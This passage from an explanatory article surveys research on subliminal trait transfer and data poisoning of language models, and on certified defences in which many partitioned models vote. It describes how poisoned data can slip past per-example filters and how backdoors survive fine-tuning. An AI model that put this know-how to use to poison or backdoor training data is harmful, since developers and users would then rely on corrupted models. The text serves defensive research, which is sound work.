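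This effect came from a tiny alignment between the gradient for copying the teacher and the gradient for reading digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part from each step, the student's accuracy at reading digits fell to 10 percent, but it copied the extra outputs as well as before. They could remove the aligned part only because they knew which trait to look for.

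### When it happens

Researchers disagree about how widespread the effect is. In Nief and colleagues' tests, it occurred when they trained a small adapter, peaked at a certain adapter size, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions before the question. Without the standard opening instruction the student had seen in training, only about 13 percent of its answers named wolves. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no effect from full fine-tuning in three models, and none with plain gradient descent.

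Shared starting parameters also seemed necessary. Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer when they trained one company's model on numbers generated by another's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the signal has no meaning a different model could recognise. That would explain both this result and why shuffling the numbers or rewording the text destroyed the signal.

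*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports exceptions to all of these conditions. Transfer occurred with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, and between models with different starting parameters, training data and designs. But it was much stronger when the teacher and student were copies of the same model. Among 160-million-parameter Pythia models, 97 percent of students taught by a copy of the same model had a stronger preference than every student in the comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19 percent did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would notice.

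### No single example has to look wrong

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher had used each one. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the effect in the Pythia family of models but only 5 to 36 percent in the OLMo family, so the order of the numbers probably matters more in OLMo.

This shows why a filter that judges examples one at a time can fail. Suppose the number 347 appears in 1 percent of lists from an ordinary teacher and 1.2 percent of lists from a biased one. A list containing 347 is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the biased teacher as from the ordinary one, and deleting every such list would mostly remove harmless data. In 10,000 lists, however, the number would appear about 120 times instead of 100, a gap of two standard deviations. Similar gaps for hundreds of other numbers could make the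 dataset as a whole clearly unusual. The defender would need lists from an unbiased copy of the same teacher for comparison, and even then would learn only that the data differ, not that the difference is harmful.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that poisoning of this kind can survive filters applied to the data.

### Voting instead of detecting

A certified defence comes with a proof that a certain number of poisoned examples can't change the answer to a given input. It doesn't try to find those examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence of the same name. The developer assigns each training example to one of *k* parts using a number computed from the example itself, such as the sum of its pixel values. The developer then trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every input.

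An example's contents alone determine which part it goes into, so adding a poisoned example doesn't move any of the others. It affects only one part, and therefore one model and at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of that vote. Each vote the attacker controls can reduce the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses one vote and the runner-up gains one.

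An attacker who inserts 250 examples, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor, can change at most 250 votes. The winning margin must therefore be more than 500, which requires more than 500 models. If 501 models all agree, the attacker can reduce the vote only to 251 against 250. Models rarely all agree, so a developer would want more of them. If 760 of 1,000 models vote "stop" and 240 vote "speed limit 50", the lead is 520, and changing 250 votes leaves "stop" ahead by 510 to 490. If the vote is 700 to 300, the attacker could win by 550 to 450. Altering an existing example can change two votes, because it removes the example from one part and may put the new version in another. Protection against 250 altered examples therefore needs a margin above 1,000.

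The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to use this guarantee. If the margin on an input is more than 500 and the dataset contains at most 250 inserted examples, the models would have given the same answer without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers both targeted attacks and backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't already work on a model trained on clean data, as the tennis ball does.

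The guarantee is also easy to calculate by counting votes. The corresponding problem for a single model is hard. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that finding the smallest number of label changes that would allow a linear classifier to give a chosen wrong answer is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that solves every large case quickly. In one dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough to let a classifier misclassify a particular 0 as a 4.

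### What the vote costs

Each model sees only a small part of the data, so it is less accurate. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the vote was still correct and guaranteed for half of the test pictures.

| Dataset | Models | Training pictures per model | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed insertions or deletions |
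|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |
| German road signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |

Only the handwritten digits, which are very easy to recognise, reach a guarantee of 250. On CIFAR-10 and the road signs, adding models reduced the guarantee because the models became so inaccurate that their predictions stopped agreeing. Training is fairly quick, since each model trains on little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about an hour and a quarter in total on one graphics processor. The larger burden is that the developer has to run all of them on every input.

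Khaddaj and colleagues' argument also applies to voting, which can't distinguish a planted feature from a rare but genuine one and so suppresses both. If an unusual road sign appears in only 20 of 100,000 photographs, at most 20 of the 501 models were trained on it, and the others will outvote them.

Levine and Feizi got much better results by assuming that the attacker changes only labels. All the models can then share a representation learned from every picture without its label. The vote of 400 models on road signs was 95.8 percent accurate, and for half of the test pictures it withstood 176 changed labels. That guarantee doesn't cover clean-label attacks. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also covers changed labels. It uses the models' internals to work out how much harm those labels can do, whereas the simple count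 assumes that one changed label always changes a model's vote.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least *n* clean examples to get an input right, a dataset of *N* examples can withstand only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model can learn from as few examples as possible. Splitting the 100,000 road-sign photographs among 501 models leaves about 200 for each, which would average fewer than five per kind of sign if there were 43 kinds, as in the German dataset.

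Pretraining a language model this way looks impractical. Dividing Souly and colleagues' largest corpus among 501 models would give each one about 519 million tokens. At their usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

### Guarantees for language models

Fine-tuning is more promising, because a pretrained model can learn a new task from few examples. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of calls to software tools into 500 parts and trained a small adapter on each, using the same pretrained model with a billion parameters. The 500 models' vote chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have needed at least 249 changes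 to the data, 0.5 percent of the total, to produce a different valid tool call. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel could reduce the time but would require much more hardware.

Longer answers are harder to protect, because changing one word can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker therefore offer one guarantee that no word changes and another that the attacker can't cause a particular harmful word or phrase to appear. Suppose 300 of 500 models vote for the normal next word, 150 for a harmless alternative and 50 for a harmful word. An attacker could make the alternative win by switching 76 votes away from the normal word, but would need to switch 126 to make the harmful word win.

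They also tested models trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, with the training data split into only 20 parts. If nine training examples changed, a simple vote could guarantee that the first token of the answer stayed the same for between 10 and 46 percent of prompts, depending on the model. Real attacks succeeded less often than these figures might suggest. The researchers poisoned a tenth of the preference data, far more than any guarantee with 20 models could cover. The most successful attack worked 49 percent of the time against a single model and 6 percent against the vote.

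These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. If someone had planted a backdoor in the shared model during pretraining, all 500 versions could have it and might all vote for the attacker's answer.
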